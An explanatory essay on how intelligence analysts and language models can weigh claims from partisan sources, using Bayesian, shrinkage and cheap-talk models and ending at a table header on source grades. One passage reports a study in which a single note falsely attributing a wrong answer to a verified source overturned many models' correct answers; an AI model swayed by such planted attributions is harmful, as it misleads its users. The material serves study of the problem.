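# Discounting Partisan Sources: How Intelligence Analysts and Language Models Should Weigh Biased but Informative Claims

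## Sources that take sides, and the vocabulary for judging them

A partisan source is a person or organisation with a stake in what its audience believes or does. Examples include exile groups, warring armies, election campaigns and paid advisers, any of which may be telling the truth. Intelligence services have long had to decide how much weight to give such sources. Developers of language models now face a similar problem, because their systems answer questions from documents that may be meant to persuade.

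Suppose an exile group announces that the government it fled has built a secret weapons site under a tractor factory. The group gives a location, names a front company and puts the workforce at 2,000. An analyst in a foreign ministry has until the evening to judge how credible the claim is. If she believes it and the factory makes only tractors, her government may impose sanctions or drop bombs because of an invented story, and her next warning is less likely to be believed. If she ignores it and the site is real, the weapons work continues, perhaps for years. Knowing that the exiles hate the government does not help her much, because their hatred gives them a good reason to make up the story but is also why a disaffected engineer inside the country might pass them documents.

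Analysts have discounted partisan sources both too much and too little. Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence officers in Tokyo received reports that came largely through South Korean contacts. They considered these reports unreliable and had heard too many false alarms to expect an attack, according to Finnegan's *The Evolution of US Army HUMINT* (2011). Before the 2003 Iraq war, exiles wrongly claimed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of all sorts. Naji Sabri, his foreign minister and a CIA recruit, denied it, as did Iraqi scientists whom the agency had secretly approached. Their denials were accurate, but US intelligence largely discounted them, according to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*.

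The closest match to the invented case is less clear-cut. On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear facilities, at Natanz and Arak. NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012) opens with this episode. The group had an obvious motive, and it was right on the main point, that Natanz was an undeclared nuclear site, but it got details wrong. It may also have had no access of its own. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on weapons policy, argues that the group was passing on a leak, because the United States had already watched Iran dig at Natanz and told the nuclear inspectors.

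### What "biased" can mean

Calling the exiles biased explains little, because people use the word to mean at least four things. The group might distort a number, reporting 2,000 workers when there are 1,000. It might report true facts selectively, mentioning the guards and the night deliveries but not the tractors that leave by the front gate. It might invent the site. Or it might be sincerely wrong because it trusted an informant who saw a covered lorry and guessed.

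The economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, distinguish distortion, where a report departs from the facts, from filtering, where an outlet reports some facts and leaves out others. Their example, the coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra, shows how outlets can give readers different impressions of an event without printing anything false. Fox News put the Iraqi dead at "at least 54" and The New York Times at "as many as 54". Only Fox mentioned eight captured Iraqis, only the Times mentioned the anger of Iraqis, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian corpses at the local hospital.

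The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a source always adds the same amount to a figure, a reader who knows the amount can subtract it and recover the original, as Gentzkow and colleagues point out. Subtracting a source's expected slant from a number is called a bias offset. The slant harms only readers who don't know the amount or who take the figure at face value.

An analyst cannot correct for selective reporting by subtracting the source's bias. She cannot infer the tractors from the night deliveries, so she needs a source with other interests to mention them. One-sided selection can still be useful. In the same survey, always reporting the facts most favourable to one side is the best policy for some readers' decisions. For example, someone who wants to know whether any evidence of a weapons site exists may do well to read the people who are looking hardest for it.

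An invented claim contains no information to recover, and a sincere error is easy to mistake for an invention. In *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS*, a paper on a software assistant for analysts, Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2013) draw on centuries of courtroom practice to distinguish the ways a witness can mislead. The witness may report an event he doesn't believe happened, he may believe it happened because that would suit him, or his senses may have failed him, for instance because somebody staged what he saw. A lie detector could at best catch the first of these. With exiles, wishful belief is at least as great a danger as lying, and a source who seems honest may still be prone to it.

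### Terms for judging a source

Here, bias means only a source's average error in one direction. A group whose workforce figures come out about 50 per cent too high year after year is biased. Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2016), in *Analytic Bias*, mention the game of bowls, where the word means the curve that a bowl follows as it rolls. A player who knows the curve aims to one side to allow for it, and an analyst who knows a source's bias can similarly adjust its figures. Noise is scatter with no constant direction. A group whose figures run 300 too high in one report and 300 too low in the next is noisy. Knowing this doesn't let the analyst correct the figures, but it is a reason to trust any single one less.

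Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted in general, judging by its record, access and competence. Information credibility is how likely a particular report is to be true, judging by its content and by what else supports it. If an engineer who has been right for ten years repeats a taxi driver's implausible rumour, he is a reliable source but the report has low credibility. A known liar's report can be credible, as when he says that a bridge has collapsed and a satellite photograph shows the gap. Many services record the two judgments as a letter and a number. Reliability includes both competence, meaning whether the source had access and understood what it saw, and faithful reporting. Tecuci and colleagues warn that analysts confuse the two. A general who has been inside a site is competent to describe it but may lie, while his driver may be honest but lack access because he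 has seen only the gate.

A source's track record is how its past claims compare with what turned out to be true. Suppose the exile group has named ten secret sites and inspectors have confirmed four. RFE/RL, reporting a later claim by the Iranian group about tunnels near the town of Damavand, describes its record on alleged nuclear sites as mixed, which is about as much as most readers ever learn. Calibration means matching trust to the record. An analyst's trust is calibrated if, before looking at the details, she gives the group's eleventh site about a 40 per cent chance of being real, rather than 90 or 2 per cent, and expects the group's workforce figure to be too high. The record also has to cover the kind of claim being judged, because success at locating buildings is weak evidence that a group can judge a minister's intentions.

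### Rules of thumb

Most analysts usually rely on heuristic discounting, which is quicker than modelling how a source errs. They reduce the weight of a claim by a rule of thumb about who made it. Some discounting is sensible, and Baron (2004) argues in *Persistent Media Bias* that rational readers rely less on news that may be slanted. The problem with a rule of thumb is that it fixes the size of the discount in advance, usually by allegiance alone.

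The simplest way to discount a partisan source is to ignore it. This takes no time and loses nothing if the source only ever invents. But an analyst without her own satellites who ignored the Iranian exiles in 2002 would have missed Natanz. American terrorism analysts have given up this rule. The CIA's head of analysis told the Senate that "with terrorism you can't dismiss the walk-in" (a stranger who turns up unasked with information), because sometimes the walk-in knows about the next attack. The remark appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

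Halving the claim, which seems more moderate, gives the right figure only if the group doubles its numbers. If the group adds 50 per cent, it announces a true workforce of 1,000 as 1,500, and the analyst's halved figure of 750 is too low. If the group made the site up, halving a claim of 2,000 gives her an estimate of 1,000 workers when the true number is zero. Many claims also contain no number to halve.

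Believing the source only when someone else corroborates it is the most respectable of these rules, but also the slowest. It works worst where partisan sources matter most, because few people can confirm a well-kept secret. Apparent corroboration can also come from circular reporting, in which one claim reaches the analyst by several routes and looks like several claims. The New York Times (2004) reported that a CIA review of the agency's prewar work on Iraq found cases in which it had described one source differently in different reports, so that an analyst could mistake him for two.

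The last common rule is to believe partisans when they speak against their own side. If the exiles concede that a suspected site makes tractors, the concession deserves more weight than their accusations, because they gain nothing by it. Such statements against interest are easy to recognise, but they are rare, and a shrewd source can offer a small one to make a large falsehood more believable. An analyst who accepts nothing else from a partisan will also reject much that is true. Sabri's denial was correct, but it would have failed this test because it favoured the government he served.

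All of these save time, which analysts need. *Analysis*, a chapter in the 2005 report of the Silberman–Robb Commission, a US inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes analysts who receive large quantities of information every day and, under pressure of time, work with what is readily available. A fuller assessment takes too long to repeat for every item in a morning's reading. Tecuci and colleagues list ten questions about a human source's veracity, including whether the report serves the source's goals, who might be exploiting the source, what evidence conflicts with the report, how truthful earlier reports were, and whether the source is saying what it thinks its listeners want to hear.

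Another danger is that analysts may not keep a discount partial in practice. Richards Heuer, whom Tecuci and colleagues quote at length, wrote a standard text on the psychology of intelligence analysis in 1999. He observed that analysts tend to either accept or reject information of uncertain accuracy outright. They then ignore what they rejected and forget their doubts about what they accepted.

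### How a report loses its source

An analyst cannot apply even a crude rule unless she knows who made the claim, and often she does not. Tecuci and colleagues trace an imaginary report from a foreign informant code-named Wallflower. The case officer who meets him records what he says, a translator puts the recording into English, and a reports officer edits the translation and sends it on before an analyst weighs it. Any of these three can drop or change something, by accident or on purpose, and the analyst sees only the final version.

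The analyst then writes an assessment for decision-makers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described how software searches the agencies' databases and assembles a daily reading file for each analyst, who drafts from it. The manager who approves the draft often has not read the underlying reports. When the author is senior and well established, managers may edit the text without reviewing its substance, and one analyst's view can reach the president before any equally expert colleague has checked it.

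Information about a source is usually lost when a reports officer prepares the report. The committee found that source-protection policies directed or encouraged reports officers to omit relevant detail about who the sources were, so analysts across the agencies had to rely on a vague descriptive line. In the Iraq case, the New York Times reported that the missing details included sources' links to exile organisations, which analysts would need to know to apply a rule about partisan sources. The complaint is old. A former analyst who worked on the Korean War recalls in the CIA's *A Personal Perspective* that the clandestine side of the agency rarely answered questions about sourcing. Decision-makers are even worse off, since some of them read individual reports themselves and find the same vague line.

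### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a program that produces text based on patterns in a very large body of earlier text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build one. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) as it makes mistakes. Those examples can include an exile group's statements, the government's denials and journalists' reports on both, and usually nobody has marked which were true.

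Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on what people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Questions like the analyst's, such as whether a secret weapons site exists, seldom have a known answer to check against, so the reward is more likely to reflect what a human rater found convincing.

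Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches the web or a database and places the documents it finds in the model's input beside the question. This gives the model recent facts without retraining it or changing its weights. The model is then in a position much like an analyst's, with a pile of reports and a short description of where each came from. That description can strongly affect the model's answer. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a single note that endorsed a wrong answer and attributed it to a verified source. Search results often reach a model in this form. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the correct answers.

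Training also gives models estimates of how credible sources are. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds such estimates for news outlets in models that read images as well as text. The study compares them with scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating organisation, but treats agreement only as a match with one professional standard, since the ratings are disputed. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgment when revising an answer. The models in that study hardly changed their answers more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, and a source's popularity had slightly more effect than its reliability.

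A model could learn a source's popularity or reputation from text alone, without seeing any claim checked. A model that gives the exile group little weight may have learned from many scattered reports of inspections that six of its ten sites were not there, or it may have read many articles that call the group controversial. Either would lead to the same answer about the tractor factory. The answers would differ only for a source whose reputation is worse or better than its record. Does a model learn how accurate a source is, or only what the people who wrote its training data said about it?

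## Theory: how much a biased report should change a belief

To judge whether an analyst or a language model trusts a source too much, we need some idea of how much trust is right. Probability theory gives an answer when the source's habits are known and fixed. Game theory, the study of people who anticipate one another's choices, covers the harder case, where the source expects the analyst to correct for its slant and adjusts its claims to allow for that.

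### Accusations and denials

Take the tractor factory again, and reduce the exiles' announcement to a yes-or-no claim that weapons work goes on there. Before she hears it, the analyst puts the chance at 0.30. To update, she needs two rates: how often the exiles would make this accusation if it were true, and how often they would make it if it were false. Suppose the rates are 90 and 60 per cent. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, 1.5, which is how much more probable the accusation is if the charge is true. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then a single multiplication:

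posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.64, and dividing 0.64 by 1.64 converts the odds back to a probability of about 0.39. So an accusation from a group that would accuse an innocent factory more often than not still raises her probability by nine percentage points.

Now suppose the same group announces that the factory makes only tractors. It would say this 10 per cent of the time if the charge were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and her belief falls to about 0.10. That is a drop of twenty points, more than twice the rise the accusation produced. Statements against interest therefore need no special rule, because their extra weight follows from the same two rates. A denial carries much less weight if the exiles clear guilty sites 30 per cent of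 the time, perhaps to look fair-minded. The ratio is then 0.75, and her belief falls only to 0.24.

If a group accused every factory, its accusations would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral because it leaves every prior belief unchanged. Ignoring a source is right only when its reports are neutral, and a group's hatred of the government doesn't by itself make its reports neutral.

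The two rates depend on the claim as well as on the source. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) describe an ideal listener who considers how much a speaker cares about her welfare and what he gains if she acts on his advice. In their simulations, the listener learns nothing from a purely selfish speaker who profits from the action he recommends. She is willing to believe a speaker who gains nothing from it, and she trusts a fully altruistic speaker whatever he gains. By this reasoning, an analyst should discount the exiles' claims about a railway timetable less than their claims about a bomb.

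Often a source reports a piece of evidence and leaves the conclusion to the analyst. Say the exiles report a lead-lined lorry leaving the factory at night. She has to ask whether there was a lorry and, separately, what a lorry would mean. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a study for the US Army, gives the formula for combining the two steps:

P(report if site is real) = P(report if lorry) × P(lorry if site is real) + P(report if no lorry) × P(no lorry if site is real)

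The same sum, using the chances of a lorry at an innocent factory, gives the other half of the ratio. Suppose such lorries leave 80 per cent of real sites and 20 per cent of innocent factories. If the analyst saw one herself, the likelihood ratio would be 4. If the exiles report a lorry 80 per cent of the time when there was one and 20 per cent of the time when there wasn't, the ratio for their report is 0.68 divided by 0.32, or about 2.1, which looks like a discount of about half.

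But suppose the exiles report a bomb casing, which would turn up at 99 per cent of real sites and 1 per cent of innocent ones. The casing would have a ratio of 99 if the analyst saw it directly, but the exiles' report of it, with the same error rates as before, has a ratio of only 3.9. A flat discount of a half would have left the ratio near 50. No report from this source can have a ratio above 4, because the source is only four times as likely to report something that happened as something that didn't. The analyst should therefore discount a report more heavily when the evidence it describes is more conclusive. Johnson found that people tended to multiply by a fixed factor instead, and showed that the resulting error grows as the source gets worse and the evidence more striking.

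The formula assumes that the exiles misreport lorries equally often whether or not the site is real. That is reasonable for a neutral but careless observer. But a partisan who has already decided that the site is real may see more lorries there, in which case the analyst needs separate error rates for real and false sites.

### Correcting a number

For numerical claims, the simplest useful model treats a report as the truth plus a bias plus noise. Suppose the exiles say that 200 weapons engineers work at the site. Based on similar sites, the analyst had expected about 100, with a standard deviation of 30. (The standard deviation, or s.d., measures spread, and its square is the variance.) The group's past figures suggest that it adds about 60, and her uncertainty about this bias has an s.d. of 20. The noise has an s.d. of 10.

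She begins with the offset. Subtracting the expected bias of 60 leaves 140, which is 40 above what she expected. She shouldn't accept the whole 40, because some of it may be extra bias or noise. If she moves a fraction w of the way, her expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × prior variance + w² × (variance of the uncertain bias + noise variance)

The first term is the error from moving too little when the site really is unusual, and the second is the error from swallowing the source's mistakes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction:

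w = prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the uncertain bias + noise variance)

Here that is 900 / (900 + 400 + 100), or 0.64. This is shrinkage, and it gives an estimate of 100 + 0.64 × 40, about 126 engineers. If all three quantities follow bell curves, this is also the exact Bayesian answer, with a remaining standard deviation of about 18. (For a source that inflates by a percentage, the same calculation works on logarithms.)

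A flat halving, which moves her estimate halfway from her prior to the claim, gives 150. Because it has no offset for the exiles' usual exaggeration, every claim above 100 raises her estimate. If the exiles had said 160, she should have stayed at 100, because that is what they would be expected to say about an ordinary site. If they had said 130, she should have lowered her estimate to about 81, because a group that usually adds 60 had reported only 130. Halving would have raised it to 115. The two methods agree only at a claim of 370, which is more than five standard deviations above what she had reason to expect from this source.

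The formula also shows why even many reports from one camp provide so little evidence. If the camp sends ten reports, the noise mostly averages out, but all ten share the same bias. The table compares several sets of reports. Each set averages 200, and each source has an expected bias of 60.

| What the analyst has | Estimate | Remaining s.d. |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 126 | 17.9 |
| Ten reports sharing one bias | 127 | 16.8 |
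| Two reports with separate biases | 131 | 14.0 |
| Ten reports with separate biases | 138 | 6.9 |

Nine extra reports from the exiles reduce her uncertainty by about one engineer. A single report from someone whose errors are unrelated to theirs would reduce it more. If she mistakes ten reports from one camp for ten independent ones, she will think she is within about 7 of the truth when her typical error is about 19. That error is larger than if she had read one report and weighed it properly. She would gain much more by studying the group's old figures to estimate its bias. If she knew that the bias was exactly 60, one report would bring her to within about 9 of the truth.

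### Sources that anticipate the correction

The analysis so far assumes that the exiles' habits are fixed, but if they learn that the ministry subtracts 60 from their figures, they can add another 60. According to the introduction of *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, economists who study sources that think ahead like this have mostly considered those who can say anything without penalty and those who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

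*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses sources who can say anything, a setting usually called cheap talk. Suppose the state of the weapons programme is a number from 0 (no programme) to 1 (a finished bomb), with every value equally likely. The ministry wants its response to match the true value, while the exiles want a response 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants. Both sides know all of this, but only the exiles know the true value.

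Complete honesty can't last. If the ministry believed the exiles' exact figures, they would report 0.1 too much; if it subtracted 0.1, they would add 0.2. Only a coarse message can last. Suppose the exiles say only "small" or "large", and the ministry responds to each with the average value it could mean. At some true value *a*, the exiles are indifferent between the two words. "Small" then means anything from 0 to *a*, and the response is *a*/2. "Large" means anything from *a* to 1, and the response is (1 + *a*)/2. The exiles are indifferent when the response they want, *a* + 0.1, is exactly halfway between those two. Solving gives *a* = 0.3, with responses of 0.15 and 0.65.

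Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, restate the general formula for the cut-off points, where *N* is the number of messages, *n* counts the cuts from the bottom and *b* is the bias:

*a*ₙ = *n*/*N* − 2*n*(*N* − *n*)*b*

With a bias of 0.1, a third message would put the lowest cut below zero, so the exiles can sustain at most two. With a bias of 1/40 they can sustain up to four, and with a bias of 1/4 or more they can convey nothing.

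The model is stylised, but two of its results are useful to an analyst. A coarse message from a biased source can still convey a lot of information. In this example, the two words remove about 63 per cent of the ministry's expected squared error. "Small" narrows the value to a range 0.3 wide and "large" only to one 0.7 wide, so "small", the message that runs against the exiles' wishes, is again more informative. A strategic source's exact figures, however many digits they have, may mean no more than "large".

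There is always another equilibrium, a pattern that neither side gains by leaving, in which the ministry ignores the exiles and the exiles therefore have no reason to say anything informative. Ignoring partisans can look justified because the policy itself has made their reports worthless.

### When a biased adviser is worth having

The political scientist Randall Calvert argued in 1985 that a rational decision maker may prefer advice slanted her own way, even when neutral advice is at least as easy to get and she puts no value on the slant itself. Cheap talk theory, by contrast, suggests that a less biased adviser is always better.

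A version of the argument in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) shows why. A minister is considering sanctions, which she values at 4 plus an unknown amount between −10 and +10. Without advice, she goes ahead and expects to gain 4. An adviser who knows the unknown amount can tell her yes or no, and he says yes whenever that amount plus his own lean is above zero. Under the paper's formula, a neutral adviser raises her expected gain to 4.5. An adviser who shares her lean of 4 raises it to 4.9, the maximum possible. An enthusiast with a lean of 8 raises it to 4.5, the same as the neutral adviser. An opponent with a lean of −2 or below does not raise it at all, because she would go ahead even if he objected.

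The neutral adviser sometimes objects to sanctions that the leader would still have found worthwhile. The enthusiast sometimes lets through sanctions that the leader would have regretted, but his objections are informative. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies this to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns leaders of harm in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. The exiles' denial, with its ratio of 0.25, is another example.

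The argument treats the minister's lean as a matter of values, and so as beyond dispute. This limitation matters for intelligence because if her lean is really a mistaken belief about the facts, an adviser who shares it will seldom correct her. Letterie and Swank also show that a minister who needs a sceptical parliament's approval may choose an adviser closer to parliament's views than to her own, and give up some information to do so. An analyst reading such an adviser's report would benefit from asking whom the minister hired him to convince.

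### What silence reveals

In theory, a source who can hide evidence but not forge it is easier to deal with. Milgrom's example is a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and may show or conceal any of them. If showing them costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something, she should assume that anything he conceals is very unfavourable, so his best reply is to show everything.

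Suppose the exiles have one photograph of the factory, and its strength as evidence of weapons work can be anywhere from 1 to 5. They would certainly publish a 5. If they publish nothing, the analyst can infer that the photograph is a 4 at most, so exiles with a 4 would publish it to keep the analyst from assuming it is weaker. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until the analyst can only conclude from silence that the photograph is a 1.

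In practice the analyst rarely knows whether there is a photograph. Suppose her prior is again 0.30, the exiles have a photograph half of the time, it always shows the truth, and they publish it only if it is incriminating. Then silence has a probability of 0.5 if the site is real and 1 if it isn't, so silence lowers her belief to 0.18. Her belief would fall to zero if they were certain to have a photograph, but only to 0.28 if they had one a tenth of the time. So how much silence should count depends on the source's access, which source-protection rules tend to strip out of a report. She also has to know which way the source leans. If it might secretly favour either side, she can't tell which kind of evidence the source is hiding.

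### Trust that a source means to spend

The exiles will come back with other claims, and a source who expects to report again has reason to be honest for a while. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can build credibility by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can gain by exploiting it. In Bils, Judd and Smith's (2024) summary of this line of work, a source typically builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

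A good record may therefore be no evidence that an informant is acting in good faith. Suppose a new informant is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy. If an enemy would lie about small matters 20 per cent of the time, ten true reports on small matters raise the chance that the informant is a friend from 0.50 to 0.90. If an enemy would instead tell the truth about small matters until something important came up, the same ten reports leave the chance at 0.50, because both kinds of informant would have sent them. Intelligence services use this technique themselves, since a double agent has to hand over genuine secrets to gain the other side's trust.

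An enemy who has gained a ministry's trust must choose when to use it for a lie. Suppose that each further report the ministry trusts is worth 2 to him and a successful lie is worth 10. He does better to wait while he expects more than five further reports, and to lie once he expects fewer. The danger is therefore greatest when the stakes jump or the relationship is about to end, and an exile group that sees a war coming may face both at once. Bils and colleagues study a related trick, in which a spy leaves secret information unused for a time to seem ignorant, and the target grows less careful. A source that has missed several chances to embarrass an opponent may therefore have had the means to do so.

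### Several sources

When analysts doubt one source, they usually look for others that corroborate it. If five separate groups made the accusation against the factory, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and their errors were independent, the analyst could multiply the ratios to get 7.6, and her belief would rise from 0.30 to 0.76. If four of the groups had merely repeated the first, her belief should still rise only to 0.39.

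To weigh a second report, an analyst should ask how probable it is *given the first*, both if the charge is true and if it is false. A group that copies whatever the exiles say will repeat the claim with the same probability in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the repetition should not change the analyst's belief. The wording of the reports may not reveal this circular reporting. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) describes NATO's grading scale, which reserves its top mark for claims "confirmed by other independent sources". An officer can vouch for that independence only by tracing each report back to whoever first made the claim.

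Many analysts would rather hear from both sides. Averaging the two reports also averages their biases, so the exiles' exaggerations and the government's denials cancel only if they are equal in size, and there is no general reason why they should be. If the exiles add 60 engineers and the government hides 20, the average is 20 too high.

Opposed sources can still make each other more accurate if they know about each other. Krishna and Morgan model two fully informed experts who advise one decision maker in turn and in public. For example, on the earlier scale from 0 to 1, a government spokesman who wants a low response speaks before the exiles, who want one 0.1 too high. The ministry adopts the spokesman's figure unless the exiles name one at least 0.2 higher, in which case it adopts theirs. If the truth is 0.5, the exiles' favourite response is 0.6. If the spokesman says 0.5, the exiles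 can accept it or force 0.7. Both are 0.1 from what they want, so they have no reason to object. If he says 0.45 instead, they can force 0.65, which suits them better. He would then get a higher response than if he had been honest, so he tells the truth.

In this arrangement the ministry learns the exact value whenever it is below 0.8. Its expected squared error is less than a fortieth of what it would be with the exiles alone. Even a rather dishonest spokesman can be useful, because he and the exiles keep each other more honest.

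Two sources biased in the *same* direction do not improve each other's reports this way. Krishna and Morgan compare an expert with a bias of 1/40, whose advice alone leaves an expected squared error of 0.0083, with a panel that adds a second expert biased by 1/9 in the same direction. In the best equilibrium in which both experts' messages matter, the error rises to 0.0247, because the presence of the more biased expert makes the other less precise. The decision maker does best to listen to the less biased expert alone. But both experts in this model know the same facts, so a second exile group with different informants could still add information.

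Two experts with opposing biases convey nothing, alone or together, if both are extremists, meaning that each would prefer the most extreme response in their own direction whatever the truth. Krishna and Morgan call this the crossfire effect, after an American television programme that set a right-wing extremist against a left-wing one. A government that denies everything and exiles who want an invasion may both be extremists in this sense, in which case an analyst learns nothing from hearing both. The order of speaking can also matter, because when an extremist is paired with a more moderate expert, the moderate has to speak last for the pair to convey any information.

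The arrangements that extract the whole truth on a single question are also fragile. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that they break down if there is any chance that an expert has made an honest mistake. The result changes when the question has two parts. Battaglini's example is the 1977 US House of Representatives debate over the Clean Air Act, where environmental groups supplied evidence about health and the car industry supplied evidence about jobs. A good deal of information reached the House even though the two sides' interests were opposed.

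The idea behind the theorem is to ask each source only about matters on which it wants the same thing as the listener. Suppose the ministry's ideal outcome is a point on a map, and the exiles' ideal is due east of it. The exiles will try to pull the ministry towards them on any east–west question, but they can be honest on a north–south question because they want what the ministry wants. A second source whose ideal lies due north can be honest about east and west. Together, the two answers fix the position. The method also works when the sources' ideals lie in other directions, as long as the two ideals and the ministry's own are not all on one line.

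In the published version, Battaglini (2002) found that this can produce full honesty however large the conflict of interest is. The result assumes that the possible facts have no limits. When they do, as with a count of engineers, which can't fall below zero, large biases in sufficiently different directions can again rule out full honesty. For an analyst, the theory suggests asking exiles about things their cause doesn't depend on, such as who runs a ministry or how its offices are laid out.

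### Learning reliability from a record

Most of the calculations so far took the source's error rates as given. The usual way to estimate them is to count how often the source has been right. Suppose the analyst starts by treating every accuracy rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the source has been right 8 times out of 10, her best estimate of the probability that its next claim is right is (8 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.75. The added 1 and 2 keep a short record from counting for too much, so a source that was right on its only claim gets 0.67 rather than 1.

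Ten cases still give only a rough estimate. With 8 right out of 10, there is a 90 per cent chance that the underlying rate lies between about 0.53 and 0.92. With 80 right out of 100, the estimate moves only slightly, to 0.79, and the range is much narrower, but few exile groups have made a hundred checkable claims.

A success rate is also different from a likelihood ratio. Suppose the group accuses 90 per cent of guilty sites and 60 per cent of innocent ones. If half of the sites it considers are guilty, 60 per cent of its accusations will be right. If only 30 per cent are guilty, that figure falls to 39 per cent, even though the group is just as likely as before to accuse a guilty or an innocent site. So an analyst who reads that a source "was right six times in ten" needs to know what share of the sites it considered were guilty, and she should not multiply that figure into a prior that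 already reflects how rare guilty sites are. To find the two accusation rates, she would also need a record of the sites the group didn't accuse, which hardly anyone keeps.

### Judging the source by the claim

Often the source has no track record, and the analyst has only the claim itself to go on. If a stranger reports something absurd, she naturally trusts the stranger less. Psychologists and philosophers, including Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, have worked out when this is rational. Oktar and colleagues list Olsson (2011) and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021) among the Bayesian models of source credibility.

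A simple model of this kind allows two types of source, one that always reports the truth and one that accuses at random half of the time. The analyst thinks the types equally likely, and the claim has a prior of 0.30. When the accusation comes, there are three ways it could have arisen:

- The source is reliable and the claim is true, with a probability of 0.150.
- The source is guessing and the claim happens to be true, with a probability of 0.075.
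- The source is guessing and the claim is false, with a probability of 0.175.

Dividing by the total of 0.40 gives her a belief of 0.56 in the claim, up from 0.30, and a trust of 0.38 in the source, down from 0.50. Both changes are correct. Her trust falls because a guesser makes this accusation half of the time and a reliable source only 30 per cent of the time, so the accusation is mild evidence of guessing. If her initial belief in the claim had been 0.80, her trust would have risen to 0.62.

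If an analyst's priors are sound, judging sources by how plausible their claims seem lets her learn about the sources without waiting for the truth to come out. If her priors are wrong, it makes her errors harder to correct. Suppose a perfectly accurate source makes a series of true claims on separate subjects, and she wrongly gives each a prior probability of 0.10. The first report raises her belief in that claim to 0.25 and cuts her trust in the source from 0.50 to 0.17. After three reports, her trust is below 0.01, and her belief in the fourth claim stays at 0.10 after she hears it. By contrast, if a source makes three claims to which she already gave a probability of 0.90, her trust in it rises from 0.50 to 0.85, whether or not any of them was true. Although each step follows Bayes' rule exactly, she ends up sure of her mistakes and trusting the sources that share them.

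A second source can break the loop if it is independent. When another source of the same kind makes the same 10 per cent claim, her belief rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and her trust in the first source rises from 0.17 to 0.33. If the second source were only repeating the first and she didn't notice, she would mistakenly raise both by the same amounts, even if the first source had invented the claim.

Under NATO doctrine, as Icard describes it, officers are supposed to judge a source's reliability and a report's credibility independently. This looks mathematically wrong, because each is evidence about the other, but it helps prevent double counting in the records. If an officer lowers a source's rating because its claim seemed implausible, and a colleague then lowers the rating of the next claim because the source is rated poorly, the first officer's hunch is counted twice. When the two ratings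 are kept separate, a later reader can combine them once.

### Inputs that analysts can rarely check

The formulas are exact, but most of the numbers that go into them are guesses. The most important number for weighing an accusation is the rate at which the source accuses the innocent. Measuring it requires establishing that particular sites were innocent, which takes inspectors, access to the sites or a war. With everything else in the first example fixed, if the exiles accuse 80 per cent of innocent factories, their accusation raises the analyst's probability from 0.30 to only 0.33. If they accuse 30 per cent, her probability rises to 0.56. She could defend either rate on the evidence she usually has.

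The estimate of 126 engineers is just as sensitive. An expected bias of 30 instead of 60 would raise it to 145, and one of 90 would lower it to 106. The group's average error last year may be no guide to its current bias if its leaders or goals have changed, or if it has noticed that the ministry corrects its figures.

The strategic models assume even more. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ministry knows exactly how far the exiles' wishes differ from its own. Krishna and Morgan's decision makers know this about their experts too, and those experts are never mistaken about the facts. A real exile group contains people who want different things, and some of them believe stories that others made up. An analyst also usually can't tell when a source is hiding something, as the buyer in Milgrom's model can, and she can't tell whether a friendly informant is protecting his credibility so that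 one large lie will be believed.

Some inputs are easier to estimate than others. The analyst can ask collectors which source first made a claim and which only repeated it, and she can check a group's old figures against later evidence. For the other inputs, she can run the calculation with the highest and lowest values she would defend. If the chance of a weapons site after an accusation could be between 0.33 and 0.56, her minister needs both figures.

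## Source grades: the rules, and how analysts apply them in experiments

An analyst hardly ever receives the rates that a likelihood ratio requires. What often comes attached to a report is a letter and a number, such as B2, under a scheme called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War, and NATO and the US Army later took it up. The letter grades source reliability and the number grades information credibility. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the labels that the Army and NATO used:

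| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
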